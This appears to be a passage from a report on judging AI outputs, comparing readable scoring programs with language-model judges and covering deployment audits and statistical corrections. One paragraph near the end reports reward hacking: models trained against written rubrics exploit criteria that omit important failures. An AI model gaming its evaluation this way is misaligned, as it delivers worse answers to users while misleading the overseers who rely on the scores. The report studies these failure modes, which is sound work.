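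None of this guarantees that a program solves the right problem. If a model misreads a question, all eight of its programs can give the same wrong answer.

### Checking a proof

A proof checker such as Lean removes nearly all doubt about whether a mathematical argument is valid. The theorem and its proof have to be in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A confident tone therefore can't sway it, as it can a judge that reads proofs. A model can generate a thousand attempted proofs, and the system can deliver any that passes without anyone needing to know how the model found it or trust the model's account of why it works.

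But the checker only establishes that the proof proves the formal statement. Suppose a user asks whether any real number x satisfies 1/x = 0. The answer is no, but Lean's main mathematics library defines division by zero as zero so that every division has a value. If a model translates the question directly into Lean, it can prove that a solution exists by taking x = 0, and the checker will rightly accept the proof. To match the question, the formal statement must also require that x is not zero.

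An auditor has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are often far shorter than the proof, to check that the statement matches the user's question. If another language model makes that comparison instead, whether the system has answered the question is decided by an opaque judgment. The proof checker also can't help choose between two valid proofs when the user wants the one that is easier to understand.

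## Trials of readable programs against language model judges

Tests and proof checks suit requests with a definite right answer, which the baker's question lacks, but someone could still write a program to score the answers. The program might add three points for a phrase like "underproofed" or "rose too briefly", and subtract four for an oven temperature outside the usual range for bread. It would have caught the mistake in C that the judge missed. People rarely write such programs because each kind of question needs its own rules, but a language model can write one in about a minute. The program then scores every answer without the model, at almost no cost, and anyone can read the code to see why an answer got its score.

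Since 2025, two research groups have compared readable programs with language models as judges. Their results vary widely with the task, the source of the labels and the language model used.

### Fifty-two programs and a weighted vote

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a system called PAJAMA. They asked GPT-4o to write its evaluation logic as Python code that returns a higher number for a better response. GPT-4o wrote 52 programs, guided by six criteria: structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality and safety. One program counts the lines that begin with a number or a bullet. Another divides the number of different words in a response by the total number of words, so repetition lowers the score.

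None of these programs judges well by itself. On the Prometheus dataset, PAJAMA reached about 59 percent accuracy with three randomly chosen programs and 82.2 percent with all 52. A plain majority vote of the 52 did about 5 percent worse, because it gives good and poor programs equal weight.

PAJAMA weights the votes with Snorkel, a tool that estimates each program's reliability from how often the programs agree. This sounds circular, but three programs are enough to show why it can work. Write each vote as +1 or −1, and let a(i) be program i's share of right votes minus its share of wrong ones. If the programs make independent errors, the average product of two programs' votes is E(i,j) = a(i)·a(j), and therefore

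a(1)² = E(1,2)·E(1,3)/E(2,3).

Suppose the three programs are right 80, 60 and 60 percent of the time, so their values of a are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The average products are 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04, and the formula gives a(1)² = 0.36, which is correct. The calculation uses no labels showing which responses were better, but it does assume that the programs beat guessing. The best weight for a program that is right with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). This is 1.39 for the first program and 0.41 for each of the others, so the first outvotes the other two combined.

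Independence of errors is a strong assumption here, since GPT-4o wrote all the programs and their keyword lists. If many of the programs reward length in slightly different ways, they will often agree, which can lead the method to overestimate their reliability.

An auditor also cannot read every part of the 2025 system, because some parts are as opaque as COMET. The safety criterion relies on a neural network trained to detect hate speech, the factuality criterion relies on another trained network, and some relevance programs rely on an embedding model.

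### What the 2025 results show

Huang and colleagues mainly compared the programs with language model judges indirectly, by training one copy of a small reward model (2 billion parameters) on the programs' verdicts on pairs of responses and another copy on a judge's verdicts. The judge was GPT-4 for the Prometheus and JudgeLM datasets and GPT-3.5 for PandaLM. Writing the programs cost $0.053. Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of the judge's labels at $184 for Prometheus, $133 for JudgeLM and $300 for PandaLM.

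Each cell in this table gives the accuracy of the model trained on the judge's labels, followed by the accuracy of the model trained on the programs' labels. The last three rows come from RewardBench.

| Test | Trained on Prometheus | Trained on JudgeLM | Trained on PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs, same dataset | not reported | 82.88 / 72.82 | 74.47 / 63.26 |
| Chat | 91.90 / 75.00 | 95.25 / 66.76 | 94.41 / 83.24 |
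| Hard chat | 38.38 / 40.57 | 48.68 / 57.35 | 42.43 / 31.91 |
| Reasoning | 82.26 / 59.54 | 73.71 / 45.71 | 79.60 / 58.52 |

The programs' labels win two of the eleven comparisons, both on hard chat. In the Prometheus win, both models scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. The JudgeLM win, 57.35 percent against 48.68, is more meaningful. But the JudgeLM model trained on the programs' labels got only 45.71 percent on reasoning, while its rival got 73.71.

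The bias tests measured the programs' own verdicts. Huang and colleagues changed an irrelevant detail in a pair of responses, then checked whether the verdict stayed the same and how often the altered response won. They compared PAJAMA with four judges of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges given here run from the lowest to the highest result among those four judges.

| Change | Same verdict: programs | Same verdict: judges | Altered response wins: programs | Altered response wins: judges |
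|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 85.9% | 26.8–58.5% | – | – |
| Gendered wording | 55.6% | 22.5–50.6% | 15.5% | 4.9–19.3% |
| Rich formatting | 58.5% | 50.7–60.6% | 27.5% | 25.6–45.8% |
| Unsupported references | 57.8% | 44.1–60.3% | 2.8% | 49.8–81.2% |

The programs almost completely ignored unsupported references, but none of the judges did. In the test of gendered wording, the programs chose the altered response more often than three of the four judges did.

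In the first row, about 14 percent of the programs' verdicts changed when the order of the responses was swapped, even though a program scores each response separately and so should never be affected by order. The voting rule is probably the cause. A program votes for the first response only if it scores higher, so every tie goes to whichever response comes second. An auditor can find this flaw by reading one formula, but needs an experiment to detect order bias in a language model judge and can't correct that bias by editing a line of code.

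### A second version, tested directly

In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) rebuilt the system with 80 programs written by Claude Opus 4.6. The programs follow ten criteria and use plain Python, with no neural networks. A program now abstains when its two scores are too close, and swapping the order no longer changes any verdict. For each dataset, the researchers used up to 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds, learn the weights and pick the best programs, leaving 8 to 21 in the final committee.

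This time the researchers compared the programs' own verdicts with those of language model judges:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Programs | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.7% | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8% | 94.1% | 98.6% | 96.4% |
| PandaLM | people | 70.4% | 75.7% | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| MultiPref | people | 72.2% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
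| Preference-700K | people and models | 67.8% | 64.0% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| All pairs | | 78.1% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 85.7% |

The programs judged 439 pairs per second, Qwen2.5-14B judged about nine, and GPT-5 judged one every ten seconds. Overall, readable rules were about ten points less accurate than a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024 and matched the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model.

How far the programs trail the judges depends heavily on who wrote the labels. They trail Qwen2.5-14B by 17 points on JudgeLM, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, but by under three on MultiPref, where each label is the majority verdict of four people. They also beat GPT-5 on MultiPref. The judges' near-perfect scores on the GPT-4 datasets suggest that they share many of GPT-4's preferences, so part of their lead there may have nothing to do with quality. PandaLM fits this explanation less well, because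 people labelled its test pairs and the programs still trailed by more than 11 points. That gap may have arisen because the PandaLM committee was tuned on labels from GPT-3.5 and then tested on labels from people.

Huang and colleagues also discarded ties and pairs on which the annotators strongly disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the close comparisons that are common in a best-of-N system.

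They also repeated the reward model experiment with new programs, 20,000 pairs per dataset and a different small model, and parts of the 2025 pattern reversed. The programs' labels now gave better results than GPT-4's on reasoning, at 60.6 percent against 55.7 with Prometheus pairs and 72.9 against 65.1 with JudgeLM pairs. On hard chat with Prometheus pairs, where the 2025 programs had narrowly won, the new ones lost by 30.0 to 38.8. So neither round is a good guide to which subjects suit programs. Averaged over all categories, the programs did better by about four points on both datasets, and writing them cost about $7, compared with about $300 to $360 for GPT-4's labels.

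### Editing the programs

One clear advantage of a scoring program over a judge is that somebody can fix it. Huang and colleagues tested this by asking a coding agent, Claude Code, to read eight of the programs and remove anything that rewarded superficial features. Among other edits, the agent deleted bonuses for numbered lists, bullets and headings that end in a colon.

| Change to one response | Verdicts changed, before and after editing | Altered response wins, before and after editing | Altered response wins with Qwen2.5-14B |
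|---|---|---|---|
| Rich formatting | 23.1% → 13.7% | 48.9% → 53.3% | 42.4% |
| Fake references | 20.3% → 17.3% | 47.1% → 43.2% | 42.8% |
| Gendered wording | 7.7% → 3.7% | 46.3% → 36.2% | 5.5% |
| Padding | 9.3% → 3.3% | 16.8% → 9.7% | 7.9% |

Most of the numbers improved, but the response with decorative formatting won more often after the edits, even though the agent had removed the bonuses that seemed to favour it. Several programs vote together, so an operator can't tell from reading each one what changing them all will do. The operator still has to rerun the old cases, as after rewording a prompt, but at 400 pairs a second this takes moments.

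Fake references are a more serious warning. They hardly ever won in 2025 and won 47 percent of the time in 2026, though the two papers may not count wins in quite the same way. The likely cause is an instruction in one of the ten new criteria that the model writing the code should look for citations, specific names, dates and numbers as signs of factual reliability. An auditor who read that instruction could have predicted the problem before running anything, but it still got into the system.

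### Mixing programs with judges

The 2026 version can send a pair to a language model when its programs abstain or disagree. With most small judges, accuracy was highest when the programs sent 32 to 42 percent of pairs to the model. With OLMo-3-7B as the second judge, the combination reached 82.2 percent accuracy and ran about twice as fast as OLMo-3-7B alone, which reached 81.6 percent. This arrangement has a drawback for auditors, because the readable programs settle the easy cases and the disputed ones go to a model whose reasons nobody can trace. An auditor can at least tell from the log which verdicts came from the programs and which came from the model.

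Programs can also serve as extra judges on a panel. Zhao and colleagues wrote 30 programs with GPT-4o, expecting them to be biased, and their method, CARE, added those that reduced error on a validation set. With the eight it added, CARE's error on a question-answering dataset was 15.2 percent lower than a majority vote's. In their main experiment on that dataset, which used no programs, CARE's error was already about 11 percent lower, so the programs seem to have contributed only a little.

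### Rubrics translated into code

PAJAMA uses general criteria that a language model helped devise. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) started from rubrics that people had written, and had three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) turn each criterion into a Python function. Each response's total is the sum of its scores from these functions, and the response with the higher total wins. Each model wrote one version with no special tools, one with two common language-processing libraries, and one with a larger set of ready-made checks, such as those for readability or emergency symptoms. This gave nine programs per dataset.

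The trials compared the readable programs with two language model judges. Qwen3-30B read each criterion and decided whether the response met it, while GPT-5.5 picked the better response without a rubric.

| Dataset | Pairs | Best of nine programs | Median program | Qwen3-30B with rubric | GPT-5.5 without rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health questions) | 255 | 53% | 48% | 52% | 64% |
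| HelpSteer (general requests) | 300 | 75% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| ArgQuality (arguments) | 94 | 91% | 81% | 76% | 90% |

Dhole and colleagues emphasise the best programs, which beat the rubric judge on all three datasets. An operator would have to choose a program before seeing the test results, so the median is a fairer guide. It beats the rubric judge on two datasets and GPT-5.5 on none. The best program leads GPT-5.5 by one pair on ArgQuality.

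The rubric judge was also a weak baseline. On ArgQuality it had to answer yes or no to each criterion, which left eight pairs tied, and ties count as failures. When the same model scored each criterion from 1 to 10, its accuracy rose from 76 to 81 percent. That change alone raised the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-14B from 65 to 90 percent, about level with the best program.

On HealthBench, any result between about 44 and 56 percent is compatible with guessing, so neither the best program nor the rubric judge did detectably better than guessing. The pairs are unusual because physicians wrote the better answers, while a language model generated the worse ones by following rubrics from other questions. A scorer that favors the usual phrasing of language models will therefore tend to pick the worse answer, which may be one reason why even GPT-5.5 scored only 64 percent.

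### Reading the code

Dhole and colleagues print some of the programs in full, so anyone can audit them. The function GPT-5.5 wrote to score an argument's cogency gives up to ten points. An argument gets one point for having at least 40 words and two for a word that signals a conclusion, such as "therefore" or "so". It gets two more for at least two signs of a premise, such as "because", "as" or "reason", and up to two for linking words. The remaining points are for evidence, mentioning an objection and repeating words from the question.

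The function never checks whether the premises support the conclusion. It also mistakenly searches for strings of letters instead of whole words, which its name would not suggest. "Reason" contains both "as" and "so". An argument that includes it therefore gets two points for a conclusion, two for its premises and one for a link, even if it has none of these. If it also has 40 words and repeats 35 percent of the main words in the question, it scores 7 out of 10.

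This function appears to belong to the version without special tools, which still picked the better argument in 81 percent of pairs. Better arguments in that dataset evidently tend to contain more of the words the program looks for, but that could stop being true as soon as someone wrote arguments to suit the program.

Claude's function for medical accuracy has a similar weakness. It treats pairs of opposites, such as "recommended" and "not recommended", as signs of contradiction, but any text that contains "not recommended" also contains "recommended". If the search works as its name suggests, the function would count two contradictions in a response which says that patients should not take a drug and that it is not recommended for children. That response would lose a point, while one without such warnings would gain three. The function also cannot detect a wrong dose. The program that includes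 it picked the better answer on 42 percent of HealthBench pairs.

These mistakes take a few minutes to find and one line each to fix, and a language model judge's rationale would not have exposed its errors so directly. But readable code is of little use unless someone inspects it, and the programs that three frontier models wrote still contained such mistakes when the researchers tested them.

### A program for each search query

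A general program has to recognise good answers to any question, so it has to rely on surface signs. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had a model write new programs for every question. Their system, ExecJudges, grades how relevant documents are to a search query. The documents come from TREC collections, part of a series of search evaluations in which assessors from the American standards institute NIST have graded the documents by hand.

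One query asks when the Salvation Army was founded. Claude Opus 5.5 receives the query, the official grading guidelines, some graded passages from other queries and a few ungraded ones from this query. It writes a program that answers yes-or-no questions about each passage:

1. Is the passage on the subject? The program looks mainly for the words "Salvation Army".
2. Does it give some answer, and is the answer exact? The program splits the passage into sentences and looks for one that contains both a founding word and the year 1865 or 1878.
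3. Is the passage dedicated to the query? Sentences unrelated to the query must make up less than 45 percent of its words, and the passage must pass a further test of focus.

A fixed formula outside the program turns the answers into a grade:

- 0 if the passage is not on the subject
- 1 if it is on the subject but gives no answer
- 3 if it gives the exact answer and is dedicated to the query
- 2 in all other cases

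Opus writes three such programs independently, and ExecJudges averages their grades and rounds down. A passage stating that the organisation was founded in London's East End in 1865 gets 3 from all three programs. Another, stating that the title "The Salvation Army" came into use in 1878, gets 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67 and round down to 0. The NIST assessors also gave these passages 3 and 0.

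The code shows that the standard comes from two years that Opus supplied itself, which an auditor can look up. The auditor can also predict that the code would mistakenly credit a passage with the exact answer if it wrongly said that the Salvation Army was founded in 1878. A language model judge also relies on its own knowledge of the Salvation Army, but leaves no record of the dates it used.

### Agreement with human assessors

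Agichtein and colleagues measured agreement with the NIST grades using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded up to 100 passages per prompt. In a second test, both methods also received 16 human grades for each query.

| Collection | Programs | Judge | Programs, 16 grades | Judge, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
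| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 (news articles) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID (research abstracts) | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

Without human grades, the programs do about as well as the judge on the first four collections and worse on the other three. The researchers used the first three collections to develop the method, so the last four are the better test. Many of the judge's figures come from single runs without significance tests, and for those the researchers advise treating differences below 0.04 as ties. On DL 2022, a version of the judge that read one passage at a time did significantly better than the programs.

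Part of the gap on TREC-COVID comes from the rounding rule. The researchers chose to round down because single programs graded too generously on the development collections, but on TREC-COVID the programs graded too harshly. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised agreement there from 0.508 to 0.576. Because the rule is explicit, the researchers could isolate its effect exactly.

The gains from 16 human grades are large, but the passages came from every grade, and selecting them that way requires knowing the grades beforehand. With the three passages that a standard keyword search ranked highest instead, agreement rose by at most 0.031.

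### Ranking systems, and ranking the best ones

TREC grades serve mainly to compare search systems. When the programs had no human grades for the query, their labels ranked the official entries in nearly the same order as the NIST labels, with a Kendall's tau between 0.87 and 0.91. Tau is the share of pairs of entries in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.87 means that about 94 percent of pairs agree. With 16 human grades, tau was 0.93 or 0.94.

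Among the ten best systems of DL 2022, tau fell to 0.244 without human grades. The programs ordered 28 of the 45 possible pairs correctly and 17 incorrectly. Landesberg's judge also had trouble ordering close competitors.

### Misses and failed repairs

Keyword programs fail when a good passage uses unexpected words. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage tells readers to think of anything in a wall other than insulation as a bridge that heat and cold will travel across. The assessors and the judge both gave it 2. All the programs, including the versions written with 16 human grades, looked for a phrase such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", found none, and gave it 0. On DL 2019 and DL 2020, the programs written without those grades gave 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that deserved 3. Most of these errors were on a handful of queries.

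The judge also made mistakes. For a query about the name of a baby nurse, it gave a score of 2 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse". The programs correctly gave the passage 0.

Someone who finds the cold-bridging error can correct that passage's grade by adding a phrase to the list. But Agichtein and colleagues tried four kinds of correction, and none raised agreement on new passages. In one of them, Opus revised each program's code based on its errors on the 16 graded passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12 percent to 3 or 4 percent, while agreement on all the others changed by at most 0.006.

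The results also depend on having a strong model write the programs. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote them, agreement on the three development collections fell to between 0.344 and 0.486. An operator who replaces the judge with a program still needs a frontier model to write it, but only once per query, and can keep using the program after the provider withdraws the model.

### From labelling to choosing an answer

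In all these trials, programs labeled pairs of responses or graded search results. No trial had a program choose among several fresh answers to one request and then measured how much the user gained. The PAJAMA figures allow a rough estimate of that gain. If quality and scores are normally distributed, a scorer with within-prompt correlation ρ orders a pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The programs' accuracy of 78.1 percent then corresponds to a ρ of 0.77, and Qwen2.5-14B's 87.8 percent to 0.93, so the programs would capture 77 percent of the possible gain and Qwen2.5-14B 93 percent. Both percentages are surely too high for four answers from one model, because the datasets left out the closest pairs.

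The more specific programs also cost $0.17 to $0.49 per query to write and take about a minute. They become cheaper than the judge only above roughly 200 to 350 documents. For the baker's four answers, the judge would cost less than a cent. One program for all queries would avoid this expense, but Agichtein and colleagues tried it and found agreement between −0.09 and 0.12. General programs did far better on PAJAMA's preference data, where style and completeness are often enough to separate two responses. An operator whose users keep asking about dense loaves could reasonably pay for one good program and reuse it thousands of times.

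It is also unclear how readable the programs are in practice. A typical ExecJudges program has about 70 lines, which a programmer can read in a few minutes, but DL 2019 alone needed 120 programs, or nearly 9,000 lines in total. Neither Agichtein and colleagues nor Dhole and colleagues measured how well people understand the code or find errors in it. A baker who wants to know why C won would still need someone to explain the search patterns.

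Publishing the rules can lead people to exploit them, a risk that both papers mention but don't test. For example, a website could add "founded in 1865" to every page about the Salvation Army. Training a model against a rule can also teach it to exploit the rule, even when nobody means to cheat. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that models exploited written criteria that omitted important failures, even when a strong language model checked the outputs against those criteria.

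Best-of-N selection can do some of this without any training, because it favours candidates that happen to contain a phrase the program overrates. With a program, though, an auditor who has found the phrase can search every answer the system has delivered and list the users who got the wrong one.

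## Evidence from judges in use, and audits with human labels

The trials described so far used test sets prepared by researchers. In a working product, a judge runs for months while the product, its users and sometimes the judge change. Only a few companies have published their experience with this, and they chose what to disclose. Their reports are good evidence that certain problems occur in practice, but not of how common those problems are.

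### School software with too many false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for teachers and students, such as lesson planners and chatbots. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that check these tools' outputs, each for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or unearned praise. Each judge returns a pass or a fail with a written reason, and analysts review the fails to decide whether the product needs changing.

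In six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and flagged 140,000 failures. A second language model re-examined the flagged cases and did not confirm the problem in 94 percent. The second model could also be wrong, so the team audited the judges' flags on 2,482 invented test cases. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags were for real failures, a precision of 0.6 percent.

The team then softened most of the rubrics, chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure, and ran many of the judges several times, flagging an output only if every run failed it. On the same test cases, the new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were for real failures, a precision of 48.9 percent.

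Surprisingly, the more lenient judges found more real failures, perhaps because the team also added stricter wording to nine rubrics for the failures it cared about most. The difference may also come from the audits, since people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules dismissed some of the earlier ones, perhaps including real failures. Any such missed failures hardly affect the conclusion, because even 43 real failures among the 4,002 earlier flags would be a precision of only 1.1 percent. But the team had tuned the judges on the same test cases, so precision on new cases is probably lower. The published figures also can't show how much each change contributed.

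Precision depends heavily on how rare failures are. If one output in 1,000 is a failure, and a judge catches every failure but also flags 1 percent of good outputs, about ten of every eleven flags are false.

The team assembled 570 invented examples of flagrant failures to check that the softer rubrics still caught them. Language models generated some of the examples, and people reviewed them all. The new judges flagged every one. Some judges were tested on as few as 12 examples, so their true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new judges miss.

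The softer rubrics are also harder to audit. The old rubric for unearned praise failed any response with three or more phrases of excessive praise close together, which an auditor could count. It also failed warm responses that gave a student specific, useful corrections. The new rubric fails a response only if the praise is unambiguously excessive and dominates the response, with the count as supporting evidence. This probably describes the failure better, but an auditor can no longer settle the verdict by counting.

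### A judge validated as a single instrument

Dear Algo, a feature of Meta's social network Threads, lets people ask for "more NBA news" or "less politics" in their feeds. Software turns the request into a search plan and retrieves matching posts, and a language model can then rerank them. A separate judge labels each pair of request and post as Irrelevant, Partial or Relevant.

*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this judge as a measuring instrument made up of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding settings (which control how the model picks each word) and the threshold. An audit validates only that combination, and only on the kind of material the auditors sampled.

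People labeled 296 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Of the 89 posts that the judge called Relevant, people agreed on 84, a precision of 94.4 percent, and called the other five Partial. The labels are uncertain, because the first three raters were unanimous on only 118 of the 300 pairs originally sampled, and an extra rater settled most of the rest. Counting every rater's vote instead lowers the precision to 85.6 percent.

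In another test, Wang and colleagues counted the posts that the same judge scored at 0.8 or higher. The audit had checked the judge's three labels but not this cutoff, so they called these posts "judge-qualified" rather than relevant. An operator who validates a judge's pass or fail verdicts and then ranks candidates by its scores should likewise not assume that the validation covers the scores.

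A randomised trial compared posts from a path that used the reranker with those from the standard path. The judge labelled 2.8 percent of the reranker's posts Irrelevant, compared with 4.8 percent of the others. However, many posts had no label, and if the missing labels were unfavourable enough to the reranker, it could have been worse than the standard path.

### Which judges choose what users see

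MagicSchool uses its judges only to monitor outputs after a model has written them, and a separate moderation system handles urgent risks to students. The Threads reranker affects what people see, but it orders posts rather than several AI-written answers to one request. In the published trial, the judge labelled posts that had already entered people's feeds, including some as Irrelevant, so it did not filter them.

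Cursor's judge does choose among AI-written solutions to the same task, and this is much closer to the baker's case. But neither MagicSchool's nor Meta's report measures recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves, for answers delivered to users. The evidence from deployment is therefore mostly about monitoring, where a bad verdict wastes an analyst's time, rather than live selection, where it gives the user a worse answer and the user may never know a better one existed.

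### When a vendor changes the judge

The pass rate of MagicSchool's judge for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in one day because the vendor had upgraded the judge's model. The team had to spend time confirming that the product had not become less accurate.

A pass rate depends on both the outputs and the judge, so a change in either can move it. Suppose the old version of a judge passed 80 percent of a baking assistant's answers in March, and the new version passes 72 percent in April. If the operator saved the March answers, they can run the new version on those too. If it passes 70 percent of them, the total change of −8 points splits into

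(70 − 80) + (72 − 70) = −10 + 2.

The new version scores the March answers ten points lower, and by its scoring the assistant improved by two points. Without the saved answers, the operator might have tried to fix an assistant that was getting better.

The same reasoning applies to a new prompt, rubric, scale or threshold, because each can change verdicts on the same outputs. For example, lowering the pass mark from 5 to 4 raises the pass rate if any answers scored 4.

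In best-of-N selection, the average score is a poor indicator of whether an update has changed the winners. Adding five points to every score can change the pass rate a great deal, but the same candidate still wins. If an update instead swaps the scores of A and C, the average stays the same, but the baker may get the wrong oven temperature. An operator therefore also needs to rescore saved sets of candidates and count how many winners change.

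Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, a Google guide for programmers, lists a judge's parts as a language model, its settings, a system prompt and a grading prompt. A record of those four is a good start, but an auditor who wants to explain an old choice, or compare it with new ones, would also need:

- every candidate, including the rejected ones, exactly as the judge received it;
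- the judge's full reply to each call, before any software extracted a score;
- the scale, the threshold and the rule for combining several runs;
- the date of each change to any part, with verdicts from the old and new versions on the same outputs.

The judge's full replies matter because later processing can hide what happened. MagicSchool runs its judge repeatedly but stops at the first passing verdict, so its log cannot show whether the remaining runs would have failed the output.

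Even complete records may not let an auditor reproduce a verdict from a judge that runs on a vendor's computers. Scale AI, which evaluates AI systems for clients, reports in *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* that identical evaluations gave different results with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It attributes this to the way vendors run the models. Many models send each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks, and vendors process requests in batches, so a result can depend on the other requests in the batch, which a customer can't record or control.

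MagicSchool treats its full rubrics as trade secrets, and Meta does not disclose its judge's prompt or model version, so outside auditors cannot rerun either company's judges without that company's cooperation.

### Correcting an average with human labels

An operator who knows that a judge is too lenient can still use it to estimate quality, provided people label some of the outputs. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, measures the average gap between people and the judge on a labelled sample and adds it to the judge's overall average:

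estimate = judge's average on all outputs + (people's average − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of a large set of outputs. On 100 outputs that people have labelled, the judge passes 82 percent and people pass 70 percent. People's pass rate is 12 points lower, so the estimate of the share they would pass in the full set is 80 − 12 = 68 percent.

People's average on the sample was 70 percent. The estimate is lower because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the whole set, which suggests the sample was slightly better than average. If the operator picked the 100 outputs at random, the gap is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is.

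The correction removes bias, but the estimate is still quite uncertain. Suppose the judge passed 15 outputs in the sample that people failed, and failed three that people passed. The standard error is then about 4.1 points, compared with 4.6 for the human labels alone, so thousands of judge verdicts have added about as much information as 25 more human labels would. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 60 to 76 percent.

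A newer version of the method multiplies both of the judge's averages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. In this example, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives an estimate of 68.7 percent with a standard error of 3.8 points. With the best weight and a very large number of judged outputs, the standard error is √(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with human labels alone, where ρ is here the overall correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. A judge with ρ = 0.5 reduces the standard error by only 13 percent, and one with ρ = 0.9 reduces it by 56 percent.

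*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applies the method to search engines in a system called PRECISE, which estimates the share of the top results that are relevant. The judge gives each result a probability of being relevant, so four results with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an expected share of 0.6. PRECISE then uses human labels to correct the average of these shares.

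On a public set of shopping searches, Divekar combined human labels for 30 searches with verdicts from Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000. Adding the verdicts cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would have given alone. The verdicts cost $946, but verdicts on only 3,000 searches gave almost the same precision.

Divekar also tested PRECISE on three versions of a working search system, using 100 human labels and 8,400 judge verdicts. The judge's uncorrected averages could not separate the versions, but the corrected averages ranked them. A later test with customers produced the same order, and the version PRECISE had ranked first raised daily sales by 4.07 percent. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a random guess would put three versions in the right order one time in six.

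Correction can also raise an estimate. The Threads judge labeled 66.5 percent of posts Relevant in the full set from which Wang and colleagues drew their audit sample. Weighting the audit results by how common each of the judge's labels was gives an estimate that people would have labeled about 82 percent Relevant. A company that reported the judge's figure would have made its product look considerably worse than people thought it was.

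Judges can also err in opposite directions on different tasks, which affects how to combine their votes. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by the research group AICET at the National University of Singapore, found that the group's judges accepted too many bad outputs. Rejecting an output when at least four of 14 judges objected reduced the largest error in the group's estimates to 2.8 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for a majority vote. A statistical correction reduced it further, to 1.2 percent, but required about 200 hours of human labelling. MagicSchool's judge rejected too many good outputs, so MagicSchool required every run to object before rejecting one. Developers need human labels or some other outside standard to tell which rule a system needs.

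All such corrections depend on the labelled sample resembling the outputs under study. If users start asking about cakes instead of bread, the old gap may be wrong. It may also be wrong after a vendor updates the judge. That is easier to fix, because the operator can keep the human labels and rerun only the judge on the same outputs.

### Why the correction does not repair single choices

An operator can't use a corrected average to find out which verdicts were wrong. In the worked example, people would have failed 15 of the 82 outputs that the judge passed, but the estimate of 68 percent applies to the whole set and doesn't identify those 15.

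The correction also doesn't change which candidate wins, because subtracting 12 points from every score leaves their order the same. A correction can change the winner only if it differs between candidates, for instance by removing more points from longer answers. That requires knowing what the judge's errors depend on, which can't be learned from the average gap.

A judge can be useful for estimating averages but nearly useless for choosing between responses to the same prompt. The precision of the corrected average depends on the overall correlation between judge scores and human labels, while choosing depends only on the correlation within each prompt.

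An operator can still use the corrected average to choose between judges. Each judge selects answers to the same requests, people label a random sample of each judge's selections, and the operator compares the corrected averages. This shows which judge selects better answers for users on average, though some of its choices will be wrong.

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, try to find the individual errors. Their method estimates, for each pairwise verdict, the probability that a person would agree with it. It starts with a small set of verdicts that people have checked and repeats four steps:

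1. A neural network learns to predict agreement from the difference between the winning and losing answers, as a reward model represents them internally.
2. The method adjusts each prediction using similar comparisons, especially ones that people have checked.
3. It adjusts the uncertain cases again, raising the estimate if they resemble reliable verdicts and lowering it if they resemble unreliable ones.
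4. People review some of the remaining uncertain cases, and their labels enter the next round.

If the judge preferred C to A and people had already overturned several similar verdicts, AURA could send this verdict to a person before the baker saw an answer. But it could easily miss an error unlike anything in the labelled set. Zhang and colleagues prove that the repeated updates converge under certain assumptions, but this does not guarantee that the resulting probabilities are right. The estimates also come from a neural network, so an auditor learns that a verdict is doubtful but gets no readable explanation.

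### Published guidance for auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends repeating evaluations to see whether scores vary, comparing verdicts with those of human experts, and using several judges, with separate ones for criteria such as accuracy and tone.

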